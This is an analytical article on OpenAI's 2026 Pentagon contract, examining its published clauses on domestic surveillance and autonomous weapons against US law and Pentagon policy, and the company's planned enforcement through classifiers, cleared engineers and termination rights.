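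OpenAI denied that money was the motive. It called the contract "completely inconsequential" beside annual revenue of more than $20 billion and said the deal was not worth the bad publicity. The figures make it unlikely that OpenAI signed for the immediate income, but they don't measure the value of becoming a main supplier to the Pentagon. Altman also said the government had not threatened OpenAI to get a deal, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). He admitted worrying that OpenAI might one day receive the same designation in a dispute over what was legal.

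The attempt to calm the conflict failed that week. Altman said OpenAI had argued against the designation before and after signing, and he publicly called it "a very bad decision". But Hegseth announced the designation before OpenAI's agreement was final and made it formal days afterward. OpenAI's talks may have made it easier for the Pentagon to break with Anthropic, because Michael already had a framework with OpenAI when he declined to give Anthropic more time. This doesn't show that OpenAI intended to undercut its rival, and Hegseth had threatened the designation before the Wednesday call.

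Altman said that OpenAI's terms "would now be available" to Anthropic, but they permitted use for all lawful purposes, which Anthropic had refused to allow without exceptions. OpenAI also believed that antitrust law prevented it from consulting Anthropic, a competitor, about terms, according to thezvi. If so, OpenAI was trying to negotiate a way out for Anthropic without being able to ask what it would accept.

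### Altman's admission of haste

Altman first acknowledged the speed on 28 February, the day after the announcement. "It was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good," he wrote on X. At that point he defended the haste, saying that OpenAI had wanted to calm things down and "thought the deal on offer was good", and that its leaders would "look like geniuses" if the plan worked.

By the evening of Monday 2 March, Altman was calling the haste a mistake. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026) is timestamped 2:58 a.m. UTC on 3 March, which was still Monday in the United States. In an internal message that he reposted on X, Altman named "one thing I think I did wrong" and wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" (SFist, 2026). He called the issues "super complex" and said they "demand clear communication". He said OpenAI had been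 trying to avoid "a much worse outcome", but he thought "it just looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026).

Five days before Kalinowski resigned, Altman conceded part of her complaint about process, though he did not say that OpenAI should have refused the agreement. His phrase "get this out" could refer to the announcement alone, and his remark about clear communication fits that reading. But the same message announced new contract language on domestic surveillance, so the problem was not only presentation.

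## What the agreement says about surveillance of Americans

OpenAI has published five sentences of contract language on surveillance, three from the February agreement and two from the 2 March amendment. In March neither the company nor the Pentagon would release the rest of the contract, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). Alan Rozenshtein, a former lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division, told the site that OpenAI could clarify its terms only by releasing the contract. A definition or exception in the unpublished text could change the meaning of any of the five sentences.

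### The clause of 28 February

Under the first sentence, "any handling of private information" in intelligence work must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), Executive Order 12333, and Pentagon directives that require "a defined foreign intelligence purpose". The Pentagon already had to obey all of these, so the sentence doesn't remove any of its existing powers, though it may give OpenAI grounds to claim a breach of contract if the Pentagon violates them.

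The second sentence rules out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". Because of the last five words, this could be either a general ban on monitoring Americans without limits or a statement that monitoring counts as constrained whenever it follows the listed laws, which would only repeat the first sentence. The digital rights group EFF asked what "unconstrained" means and who decides.

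OpenAI interpreted the surveillance clause broadly. Its spokesperson Kate Waters said the Pentagon could not use the system on Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way", according to the site techyes. Boaz Barak, also of OpenAI, said the Pentagon agreed that the contract prohibited bulk collection and analysis, but he could not point to a clause that did so, according to Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*. The published clause doesn't mention bulk analysis, so OpenAI would have to persuade the Pentagon or a court that "unconstrained monitoring" includes it.

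Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that the February text also protected only "private information". The government could argue that location records on sale to any advertiser are not private. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that US law lets the authorities buy such data and doesn't restrict them from analyzing it with AI. The original agreement was therefore weakest on the kind of data over which, by most accounts, the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic had collapsed.

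The third sentence keeps the system out of domestic law enforcement, except as the Posse Comitatus Act "and other applicable law" permit.

### Where the cited laws involve a judge

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits "unreasonable searches and seizures". A warrant requires a sworn statement supporting probable cause, which means good reason to believe that a search will find evidence of a crime. The warrant must describe the place to search and the people or things to seize. The Supreme Court generally treats a search without a warrant as unreasonable unless an exception applies, although the amendment's text doesn't require a warrant for every search.

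In 2018 the Court applied this rule to location records that the police demand from phone companies, but it did not decide whether the government may buy similar records. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) wrote that the executive branch had never published its legal reasoning for such purchases and that no independent court had ruled on them.

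FISA regulates surveillance for foreign intelligence, and its court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, normally works in secret. To wiretap someone in the United States under FISA's main procedure, officials need the attorney general's approval and then an order from this court. They must name or describe the target and swear to the facts behind the request. The judge hears only the government's side and must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The attorney general can authorize some surveillance without the court, such as monitoring lines that only foreign governments use, but must certify that it is unlikely to pick up Americans' communications.

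Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, gives judges a smaller role. It lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. Once a year, the court reviews the procedures for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching what the agencies have collected. It does not approve individual targets. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

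*Executive Order 12333* (1981), which President George W. Bush last revised in 2008, governs the intelligence agencies. Under the Department of Defense's text of the order, an agency may collect, keep or share information about Americans only under procedures that the head of the agency or its parent department sets and the attorney general approves. Those procedures must allow the collection of "publicly available" information, among other categories. The attorney general may also approve techniques that would require a warrant in a police investigation, after finding probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Electronic surveillance must still follow FISA, which usually requires a court order. Otherwise, the order relies on executive branch officials and does not require a judge's approval.

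The order sets some limits, such as prohibiting agencies other than the FBI from collecting foreign intelligence inside the United States to learn about Americans' domestic activities. But Laperruque noted that programs based on the order have gathered data on millions of people, and that the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under a different section of FISA. Compliance with the listed authorities is therefore a poor guarantee against mass surveillance.

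The National Security Act of 1947 organizes the national security agencies and provides for congressional oversight of intelligence. It does not create a general warrant requirement for surveillance.

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly authorizes it. The Act limits who may enforce the law, not what information the government may hold, and it doesn't require a judge's approval in advance. It would normally stop soldiers from searching a house for drugs on behalf of the police, but it wouldn't stop a military analyst from studying the neighborhood's phone records for foreign intelligence, because the analyst isn't enforcing the law. The agreement also makes an exception for "other applicable law", such as Executive Order 12333, which lets intelligence agencies lend expert staff to other departments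 and, when lives are in danger, to local police.

OpenAI said that later changes to these laws could not loosen the agreement, because the contract refers to them as they stood when it was signed. thezvi wrote that almost all the legal opinions he had seen rejected this claim. The published text of the February agreement supports the critics, because it gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons but no date or version for the surveillance rules, beyond the years in the names of two statutes. One of those years, 1978, is when FISA was passed, and including it can't mean that the parties intended to ignore more than four decades of later amendments.

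Congress let one of these laws, Section 702, expire on 12 June 2026. Collection can continue until March 2027 under certifications that the court approved on 17 March, according to the Brennan Center, an advocacy group. After that, unless Congress restores the section, the government will generally need a court order for each target of this kind of surveillance.

### The 2 March amendment

The first sentence of the amendment prohibits anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". It begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and again lists the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act and FISA. The second sentence states that "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable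 information".

The amendment improves on the February clause by explicitly mentioning purchased data and dropping the word "unconstrained". It is also broader than OpenAI's red line, which concerned only mass domestic surveillance, because it bans domestic surveillance even of a single person.

The phrase about applicable laws creates much of the remaining doubt. On one reading, the parties ban domestic surveillance and note that the ban is consistent with the law, so the Pentagon could not use OpenAI's models to analyze an American's calls even with a court order. On the other reading, the Pentagon may use the models for any surveillance the law allows, and the amendment adds almost nothing. The first reading is more natural, because the parties worded the provision as a promise not to conduct surveillance. But the February agreement allows "all lawful purposes", a phrase the Pentagon had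 insisted on, so the Pentagon's lawyers would have reason to argue for the second.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" also matter because intelligence agencies distinguish between intentional and incidental collection. If an agency targets a foreigner who phones a cousin in Ohio, it collects the cousin's words too. The agency calls this incidental, even though it knows that some of its targets will talk to Americans. EFF objected that the government has used this distinction for years to defend the mass collection of Americans' communications.

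The amendment protects "U.S. persons and nationals", which doesn't cover everyone in the country. The statutory definition of "United States person" in govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense* covers citizens, permanent residents, and American companies or associations that meet certain conditions. It doesn't cover a foreign student on a temporary visa, so the published amendment would not prevent the Pentagon from using the system to track that student within the United States, although the Fourth Amendment and other laws might.

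### The exclusion of the NSA

When OpenAI announced the amendment, it also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and runs much of the surveillance that has caused controversy in the United States, so the exclusion could be a stronger protection than any definition of surveillance.

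But this promise is not in the two sentences of new contract language that OpenAI published. Brad Carson, a former general counsel and under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he did not believe it was in the contract at all. He thought the Pentagon would want the models for urgent intelligence work, such as in the Iran war. Carson was not a neutral observer, since he co-founded Public First, a political group that supports AI safety regulation and is partly funded by Anthropic. His doubt is still reasonable, because OpenAI quoted contract language for its other surveillance promises but not for this one. Rozenshtein also said that a real exclusion would be in the contract, not in a tweet.

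The exclusion may also be temporary. OpenAI said in its announcement that serving the NSA would require "a new agreement", but Altman referred to "a follow-on modification" of the existing contract, which would probably be easier to arrange. Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security work, said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place".

It is also unclear how much of the Pentagon the exclusion covers. Executive Order 12333 lists the department's intelligence organizations, including the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office and the intelligence branches of the armed services. The words "intelligence agencies like the NSA" fit the first three well, but an Army intelligence unit is not obviously an agency. Laperruque considered the exclusion meaningful but asked what would happen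 in a joint task force that includes NSA staff, and whether an excluded agency could ask another part of the Pentagon to run a request on its behalf.

### A phone call inside the United States

Suppose a Pentagon office wants to record a call between a man in Detroit and his sister in Chicago, both citizens, without the consent of either, and have a model transcribe and summarize it. Under FISA, intercepting the contents of such a call from a line inside the country is "electronic surveillance". The office would generally need an order from the FISA court, based on probable cause that its target was a foreign power or an agent of one. To record the call for an ordinary criminal investigation, the police or the FBI would need a warrant from another court.

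Without either, the interception would be illegal and the agreement would bar OpenAI's models from helping with it. The February clause applies to "any handling" of private information, so the Pentagon could not avoid the bar by arguing that the model only transcribed a recording someone else had made. The amendment would also bar the help, because choosing a citizen and listening to their calls is deliberate surveillance by any ordinary definition.

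The published text best meets Kalinowski's objection to surveillance without judicial oversight in the case of wiretaps. However, existing law already requires a judge's approval for these, so OpenAI did not have to negotiate it. The amendment may go further and bar the use of the models even when a judge has approved the wiretap, depending on how the disputed words "Consistent with applicable laws" are read.

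### Americans' messages in a foreign intelligence database

Next, suppose the man in Detroit emails a business contact in Turkey whom the NSA has targeted under Section 702. The NSA lawfully collects the emails because it is targeting the contact. Months later, an analyst searches the database for the Detroit man's name to see what he wrote.

The analyst does not need a warrant for this search. The FISA court has reviewed the general rules for searches, but no judge considers whether there is a good reason to look for this man. The FBI reported 7,413 searches for Americans' communications in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. The FBI is not part of the Pentagon, and OpenAI's agreement does not cover the FBI's searches, but they show that agencies regularly look for Americans in material they collected by targeting foreigners.

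It is arguable whether the amendment bars such a search. The word "intentionally" doesn't help the Pentagon much, because the analyst chose the name on purpose. But, as Laperruque explained, the government has long maintained that "surveillance" means collecting communications, not searching them later. It could also deny that the surveillance was "domestic", since the target was in Turkey. OpenAI could answer that the amendment also bars "monitoring", and that looking up an American's private messages is a clear example of it. The published text does not define any of these words.

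If the NSA exclusion is binding, it makes this case less likely under the current agreement. But the case would matter immediately if OpenAI extended its services to the NSA, or if another Pentagon office had access to the same messages.

Whether the search lacks judicial oversight depends on whether one accepts a court's yearly review of the rules or expects a judge to approve each search for an American. Members of Congress disagree about this too. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reported an effort to revive Section 702 through the annual defense bill before a new Democratic majority, which would probably reform it, takes over. EFF and more than 25 other groups want Congress to require a warrant or other court order for searches for Americans. As of 18 November, the members negotiating the bill had not decided whether to include Section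 702.

### People in purchased location data

In the hardest case, a military office buys a large file of phone locations from a data broker, without intercepting anything, and gives OpenAI's model access to it. An officer asks which phones were at a certain mosque in Tulsa on a Friday and then traveled to New York. The model returns a list, and other purchased records link the phones to names.

The Intercept cited a 2021 New York Times report that the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had bought access to Americans' phone locations and examined their movements without a warrant. The agency's lawyers had approved the practice. When a user on X asked whether the agreement would let the Pentagon obtain or analyze commercial data at scale, Mulligan replied that the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". This was wrong, at least in the Pentagon's view of its powers, and it suggests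 that a senior OpenAI official misunderstood the main legal problem a few days after the signing.

In a post that thezvi reprinted, Carson described how a determined Pentagon lawyer might get around the amendment. The lawyer would first argue that "surveillance" has the same meaning as in FISA, which the amendment cites. There it means using a device to acquire communications. On that reading, the office in Tulsa has not conducted surveillance, because it has only analyzed records that it lawfully bought.

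"Tracking" and "monitoring" are harder for this imaginary lawyer, because Carson didn't recall any special legal definition of them. The lawyer would argue that tracking means following a particular person over time and monitoring means continuing to watch, so asking once who was on a certain street on 2 March is neither. The lawyer would also point to "the Department understands", which Carson thought was weaker than a plain statement that the limitation prohibits these things. An understanding might be only the Pentagon's current interpretation.

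The legal authorities on OpenAI's list don't give "surveillance" a single technical meaning, which weakens the argument about the word. The amendment uses "surveillance" alone, while FISA defines "electronic surveillance", and Executive Order 12333, which the February clause cites, also refers to physical surveillance and mail surveillance. FISA's definition includes "monitoring" with a device to acquire information that doesn't come from a wire or radio communication, and it sets no minimum duration for the monitoring. But these are all ways of collecting information, which gives some support to the Pentagon's view that analyzing information it already has is different.

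The amendment's express reference to purchased data is the best reply to Carson's imaginary lawyer. Courts usually try to give every phrase in a contract some effect. If buying and analyzing commercial records could never be surveillance, tracking or monitoring, the parties would have had no reason to write that the ban includes "the procurement or use" of them. The word "use" also suggests that they meant to cover more than collection. Carson himself wrote that, if the Pentagon applied it in good faith, the amendment would go beyond current law, which lets intelligence agencies analyze commercial databases of Americans. He called this a "new (and needed) restriction".

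This reply refutes the claim that purchased data is entirely outside the amendment, but it doesn't settle every case, because the phrase would still have an effect if it barred only the continued tracking of a chosen American. The amendment would clearly forbid the officer in Tulsa from using purchased records to follow one man's phone for a month. It is less clear whether it would forbid a single search that identifies everyone at the mosque. Most people would call that surveillance, and it could reveal more about a community than following one man would, but the Pentagon could argue that the search didn't target anyone or continue over time.

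The word "deliberate" creates a different problem for data that is mainly about foreigners. Laperruque gave the example of US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were Americans, the data would cover nearly a million Americans. The command could say it was looking for foreigners and found Americans incidentally, which would be harder to say about a search focused on Tulsa. Special Operations Command is also not among the intelligence organizations listed in Executive Order 12333, so the exclusion of the NSA and similar agencies might not apply to it.

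The negotiations are another reason for caution. On 27 February the Pentagon reportedly let its talks with Anthropic fail rather than give up analyzing Americans' commercial data, and three days later it accepted an amendment that appears to give that up. It may have changed its mind under public criticism, or wanted OpenAI's models enough to concede the point. It may also have read the new words as narrowly as Carson's imaginary lawyer. The published language doesn't show which explanation is right. Carson seems to have grown less hopeful within days, since he later told The Intercept that lawyers would know the language was "no guardrail at all". That goes too far, because even a narrow reading would stop the Pentagon from using purchased records to track a chosen citizen.

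### Whether the agreement requires a judge

None of the five published sentences mentions a judge, a court or a warrant. The agreement involves judges only where the laws it cites already do. Under those laws, the government needs a court order before intercepting the call between Detroit and Chicago. For the Detroit man's emails to Turkey, a judge reviews the rules each year but makes no decision about him. The government's position is that it doesn't need a judge for the purchased locations in Tulsa.

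The amendment therefore tries to ban certain uses of the models, whereas Kalinowski's words suggest placing them under a court's supervision. A ban can protect people better than a warrant requirement, because a judge might approve the warrant. But the published ban clearly covers only intercepting an American's calls without a court order and following a chosen American through purchased data. It may or may not cover searches of messages that an agency has already collected and one-time searches of purchased data, and the Pentagon could carry out both without asking a judge. OpenAI could have closed this gap by adding a sentence requiring a court order before anyone used its models to search for or identify an American.

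## What the agreement says about autonomous weapons

OpenAI has published two sentences of contract language on weapons. Under the first, the models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" if law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". They also may not take over other "high-stakes decisions" that the same rules reserve for a person. The second cites DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, and requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of any AI in such systems before deployment. The 2 March amendment dealt only with surveillance, so these were still the published weapons terms when Kalinowski resigned.

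### A ban with a condition

The contract bars the Pentagon from letting an OpenAI model independently direct a weapon only if a rule outside the contract requires human control of that weapon. Otherwise, the Pentagon may use the model for "all lawful purposes". The red line OpenAI announced is broader than its published contract language supports, because it has no such condition: "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems."

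*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that the condition cancels most of the ban. It quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who pointed out that the Pentagon can change its own policies "whenever it wants". It also quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, who thought the published paragraph amounted to "all lawful use" followed by text that was "not really operative except as window dressing". Carson, the former Army general counsel, agreed with Gao.

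Gao's description is slightly exaggerated. The clause turns some violations of Pentagon policy into breaches of contract, and OpenAI said it could terminate the contract over a breach. But the ban can't be stricter than the rules it refers to.

### Human judgment, not human control

The main rule is U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Such a weapon still counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can override it.

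Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and rank possible targets, decide when to fire and steer a missile to its target. The operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a type of target, such as a model of tank, is too general. The Bumblebee, a drone used in Ukraine, can complete an attack by itself once a human has selected the target, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. It would be semi-autonomous under the directive, even if nobody steers the final dive.

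The directive requires both kinds of weapon to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or use the phrase "human control". Its closest wording is "operator control" over the choice of targets, which is part of the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon. The directive still allows weapons without that control, but it classes them as autonomous and requires a different kind of approval. British defense doctrine does use the phrase "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

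The ban in OpenAI's contract applies only where policy requires human control, and the directive doesn't state that requirement in those words. OpenAI could argue that "human control" means the same as human judgment, which the directive requires for every weapon it covers. The ban would then apply to all of those weapons, but the parties would have had little reason to include that limit. The Pentagon could argue that judgment is different from control, so the directive never triggers the ban. The Pentagon's reading fits the directive better, although OpenAI's fits what the company told the public.

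Michael Horowitz oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive. He told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that the directive covers how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons, while separate policies and the law of war make commanders responsible for each use of force. Commanders must distinguish military targets from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. Horowitz also described a radar-guided missile, in service since the 1980s, that finds and destroys a radar without human supervision after a pilot launches it. The existing rules evidently allow the human decision to come well before the weapon finds its target.

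The Intercept reported that Altman described the principle as "human responsibility for the use of force" when he announced the agreement. Responsibility is a weaker standard than authorization, because a commander can be responsible for an attack that he never specifically approved.

Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote that a Pentagon AI memorandum in January had "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgment. The directive itself seems to have remained in force, because a defense official was still citing it in mid-2026, telling NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop". This is true only if switching on the weapon counts as being in the loop, since the directive explicitly covers weapons that need no human input after that.

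### Review, exemptions and testing

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must also approve it before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official at the development stage is Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who also negotiated OpenAI's agreement.

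The officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment and that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask an operator for further input. The officials also consider the risk to people and objects that aren't targets, the plans for testing and a legal review.

The U.S. Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this approval, along with weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. It also exempts supervised systems that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, or that defend bases and crewed ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks. These defensive systems may choose only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment and not people. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review of any weapon "in cases of urgent military need", but the waiver doesn't cover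 the general requirements for testing and human judgment.

The directive thus sets up a process for approving autonomous weapons and does not ban them. When the Pentagon released it, Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Outside experts told Breaking Defense that the new version made the review process clearer without adding any major limits.

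It is hard to know how strict the reviews are. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through one, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). A defense official would not discuss individual weapons at a briefing in January 2023, and DefenseScoop (2023) got no clear answer later that year. The lack of known reviews could mean that the military had built few weapons that needed one, judged most of its weapons exempt, or kept the reviews secret.

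The testing requirement is more specific. Weapons must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior that nobody designed. Later software changes need further tests. The requirement addresses Amodei's objection about reliability. Horowitz agreed with Amodei that current models weren't ready for autonomous weapons, and found it hard to imagine a large language model passing the Pentagon's review. He said it was unclear how testers should evaluate such models for weapons.

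Testing doesn't address Kalinowski's objection, though, because she asked for human authorization. A weapon can pass every reliability test and still kill people whom no human chose as targets.

### Whether the Pentagon could loosen the rules

OpenAI claimed that later rule changes could not loosen the contract. This claim has more support for weapons than for surveillance, because the contract cites the directive by date, 25 January 2023. thezvi thought the date might preserve that version, but considered the directive "little practical barrier" anyway. But the date appears only in the sentence on testing. The ban on directing weapons refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date, so it most naturally means whatever policy is in force when the Pentagon uses the model.

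Howard and Versweyveld argued that, in any case, US courts would not let a contract lock in the law as it stood at signing. Their most relevant example is *United States v. Winstar* (1996), about savings banks whose contracts required them to follow "all applicable statutes". In their account, the Supreme Court held that this included statutes passed later. Some of their other cases are less relevant because they involve new laws that made it illegal to keep an old promise. For example, Congress banned free railroad passes, so a railroad could no longer honor the lifetime passes it had given a couple. If the Pentagon relaxed its own weapons policy, it could still legally keep a stricter promise to OpenAI. The parties could have written such a promise into the agreement, but the published text doesn't contain one. The issue gained practical importance in June 2026, when a presidential memorandum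 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

### Three weapons

Some weapons would meet Kalinowski's standard if she meant approval of a class of attacks, but not if she meant approval of each attack. For other weapons, the result is the same under either reading.

A model could read drone video and intelligence reports and rank possible targets for an officer, who approves or rejects each strike. It would be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review if it were treated as part of a weapon system. If it were treated as planning software in a data center, the directive might not cover it at all, because it excludes systems that aren't weapons. CSIS proposed treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition.

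OpenAI's contract allows the ranking model because an officer makes the decision. Where Pentagon rules require the officer's approval, the clause on "high-stakes decisions" also prevents the model from replacing the officer. Of the published terms, this clause comes closest to Kalinowski's standard, and the arrangement meets her standard even if she meant approval of each attack.

The approval may not mean much if the officer has no time to check the ranking. Horowitz called this problem automation bias, the tendency to trust software more than its reliability justifies. He worried about it more than about autonomous drones, especially among senior leaders who use dashboards such as Maven. NOTUS noted reports that Claude had helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US campaign in Iran. That averages one attack about every minute and a half, but many officers would have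 been working in parallel, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target.

Horowitz described a drone that attacks any target of an approved type within an area. It flies there, compares what it sees with images of Russian tanks and destroys the first match. The directive classifies this drone as autonomous because the operator has chosen a type of tank, not a particular group. It needs senior approval before development and fielding, unless the deputy secretary grants a waiver. After that, a commander may launch it without approving the tank it hits.

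The drone's recognition program would probably not come from OpenAI. But if an OpenAI model directed a group of such drones, the contract would forbid this only if some rule required human control. The directive lets the Pentagon approve these weapons without a human choosing each target. It mentions people who "authorize the use of" autonomous weapons, but they don't have to approve each attack. Whether the drone meets Kalinowski's standard depends on whether she wanted a person to approve every attack or accepted approval of a class of attacks.

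A system that fires at incoming missiles is easier to accept. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships, can shoot down missiles automatically when too many are approaching for its crew to handle. Horowitz said about 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons of some kind since the 1980s, often with simple, predictable software. The directive classifies a supervised system like the Phalanx as autonomous but exempts it from senior review because it defends a crewed ship and targets equipment rather than people.

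A rule requiring approval of each shot could make the Phalanx useless against the attacks it was built to stop. Kalinowski probably wasn't objecting to the Phalanx, because she wrote of "lethal autonomy" and the gun's intended targets are missiles. OpenAI's broader red line has no exception for defensive weapons, so it would bar the company's models from directing the Phalanx. The contract's narrower ban probably wouldn't, because Pentagon policy lets the gun choose its targets while an operator supervises.

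### Cloud and edge

OpenAI's main assurance on weapons was that the agreement restricted its models to cloud deployment, since in its view a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on local hardware. The company said it was "confident" that the Pentagon could not use its models to power autonomous weapons.

The argument depends on jamming, because a drone that relies on a distant model for instructions may stop working when its link is jammed. Horowitz said some Ukrainian drones already carry software that can finish an attack if jamming cuts the link in the last kilometer. He was "reasonably sympathetic" to OpenAI's distinction and thought that a system that can't run at the edge can't be in an autonomous weapon.

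Horowitz presented this as following almost by definition, but the directive's definition doesn't mention where the software runs. A weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human input is autonomous whether the selection happens on board or remotely. His claim is better understood as a generalization about engineering. It is most convincing when the enemy has good jamming equipment, and much less so when the enemy can't interrupt the link.

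A cloud model could also choose the targets before the drones attack. Suppose it analyzes surveillance video, selects twelve trucks and sends their positions to twelve drones. Each drone then needs only a small program to recognize its truck, and can finish the attack even if it loses contact. If no person approved the list, the cloud model has selected the targets, even though the drones run no OpenAI software.

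Anthropic raised a similar objection, according to an Atlantic article by Ross Andersen that Transformer quoted. It rejected OpenAI's premise and described the difference between cloud and edge as "less a wall and more of a gradient". Battlefield networks can connect drones to cloud data centers, and armies have a reason to keep them connected because the more capable models run there. Transformer added that drones like those in Ukraine often use a cheap onboard computer to recognize targets and leave the rest to the cloud. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought the cloud restriction made little difference because its models would have run in the cloud anyway.

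The cloud restriction rules out one important use, putting an OpenAI model inside a drone. It doesn't rule out directing drones from a data center, which is the use that the contract's word "direct" describes best. OpenAI's confidence therefore also depends on the contract's conditional ban and on the classifiers and cleared staff it planned to use. The published contract language doesn't include the cloud restriction, so it is unclear how the parties define the edge. For example, a server in a command vehicle near the front could arguably count as cloud or edge.

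### The drone swarm contest

Before the February agreement, OpenAI had partnered with two defense technology firms in a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled software for drone swarms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (13 February 2026). Unnamed people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets.

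Applied Intuition, one of the partners, gave OpenAI the "mission control" part in its bid, according to DroneDJ (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would ensure that its tools were used in line with its policies. The Decoder reported that several defense officials wanted to limit generative AI to translation and not let it control the drones' behavior.

If a commander orders drones to destroy the radar on a certain hill, the commander has chosen the target and the translation model only has to pass the order on. But if the order is to "clear the valley," some person or program must decide what to attack there. If the model decides that, it is helping to select targets, even if its official job is to handle speech. The reports don't indicate that OpenAI's model did this, or that anyone used it in combat.

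### What the text leaves to the Pentagon

The published terms bar the Pentagon from letting an OpenAI model make a decision that the Pentagon's own rules reserve for a person, and from using AI in a weapon without testing it. They let the Pentagon decide how much human judgment is appropriate, whether having a person approve a launch is enough, and whether targeting software in the cloud counts as part of a weapon.

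If Kalinowski meant that a person must authorize each lethal attack, the agreement doesn't meet her standard. If she meant only that a person must authorize the weapon's use, the Pentagon's current policy largely meets it, because the policy is based on the assumption that someone activates the weapon and is responsible for the result. But the published contract gives OpenAI no clear right to insist on that protection if the policy changes.

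## Who could enforce the agreement's limits

The published terms leave many decisions to the Pentagon, so their value depends on whether OpenAI could detect a forbidden use and stop it. The company named four ways to do this: control of its own safety stack, classifiers that check for forbidden uses, employees with security clearances, and the right to terminate the contract. On 2 March, the week Kalinowski resigned, Fortune described the technical safeguards as systems that OpenAI "plans to build".

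### The safety stack and its classifiers

OpenAI said it would not give the Pentagon models without safety training. Because the models run in the cloud, requests pass through a safety stack that OpenAI controls. A classifier can block a request or an answer, or let it through and flag it for a person to review. OpenAI said it could update the classifiers and "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines.

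A refusal or a block takes effect immediately, without anyone at OpenAI having to act. The procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman therefore thought the safety stack might be the most meaningful protection in the agreement (*Military AI Policy by Contract*, 2026). A flag is weaker because someone with a clearance has to read it and the company then has to act on it.

Classifiers work best when the violation is visible in the request. A request to profile everyone who attended a protest is easy to recognize, but the search for phones at a Tulsa mosque is harder because it may look like ordinary data analysis. A classifier also cannot detect how carefully an officer reviewed a list of targets. Surveillance of a whole population would take many requests and might produce a recognizable pattern, but OpenAI could find the pattern only if it kept records of use and let its staff examine them. OpenAI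 has not published any contract language on whether it may keep and examine such records on a classified network, and its announcement included no figures for how often the classifiers catch forbidden uses.

### Employees with clearances

OpenAI promised to send engineers to help the government use the models and to keep safety researchers "in the loop". An engineer who connects an office's databases to the model would learn what data the office has and what it wants to know, which a classifier might miss. Transformer was skeptical of the agreement overall but granted that the engineers might let OpenAI see more of how the Pentagon uses its models.

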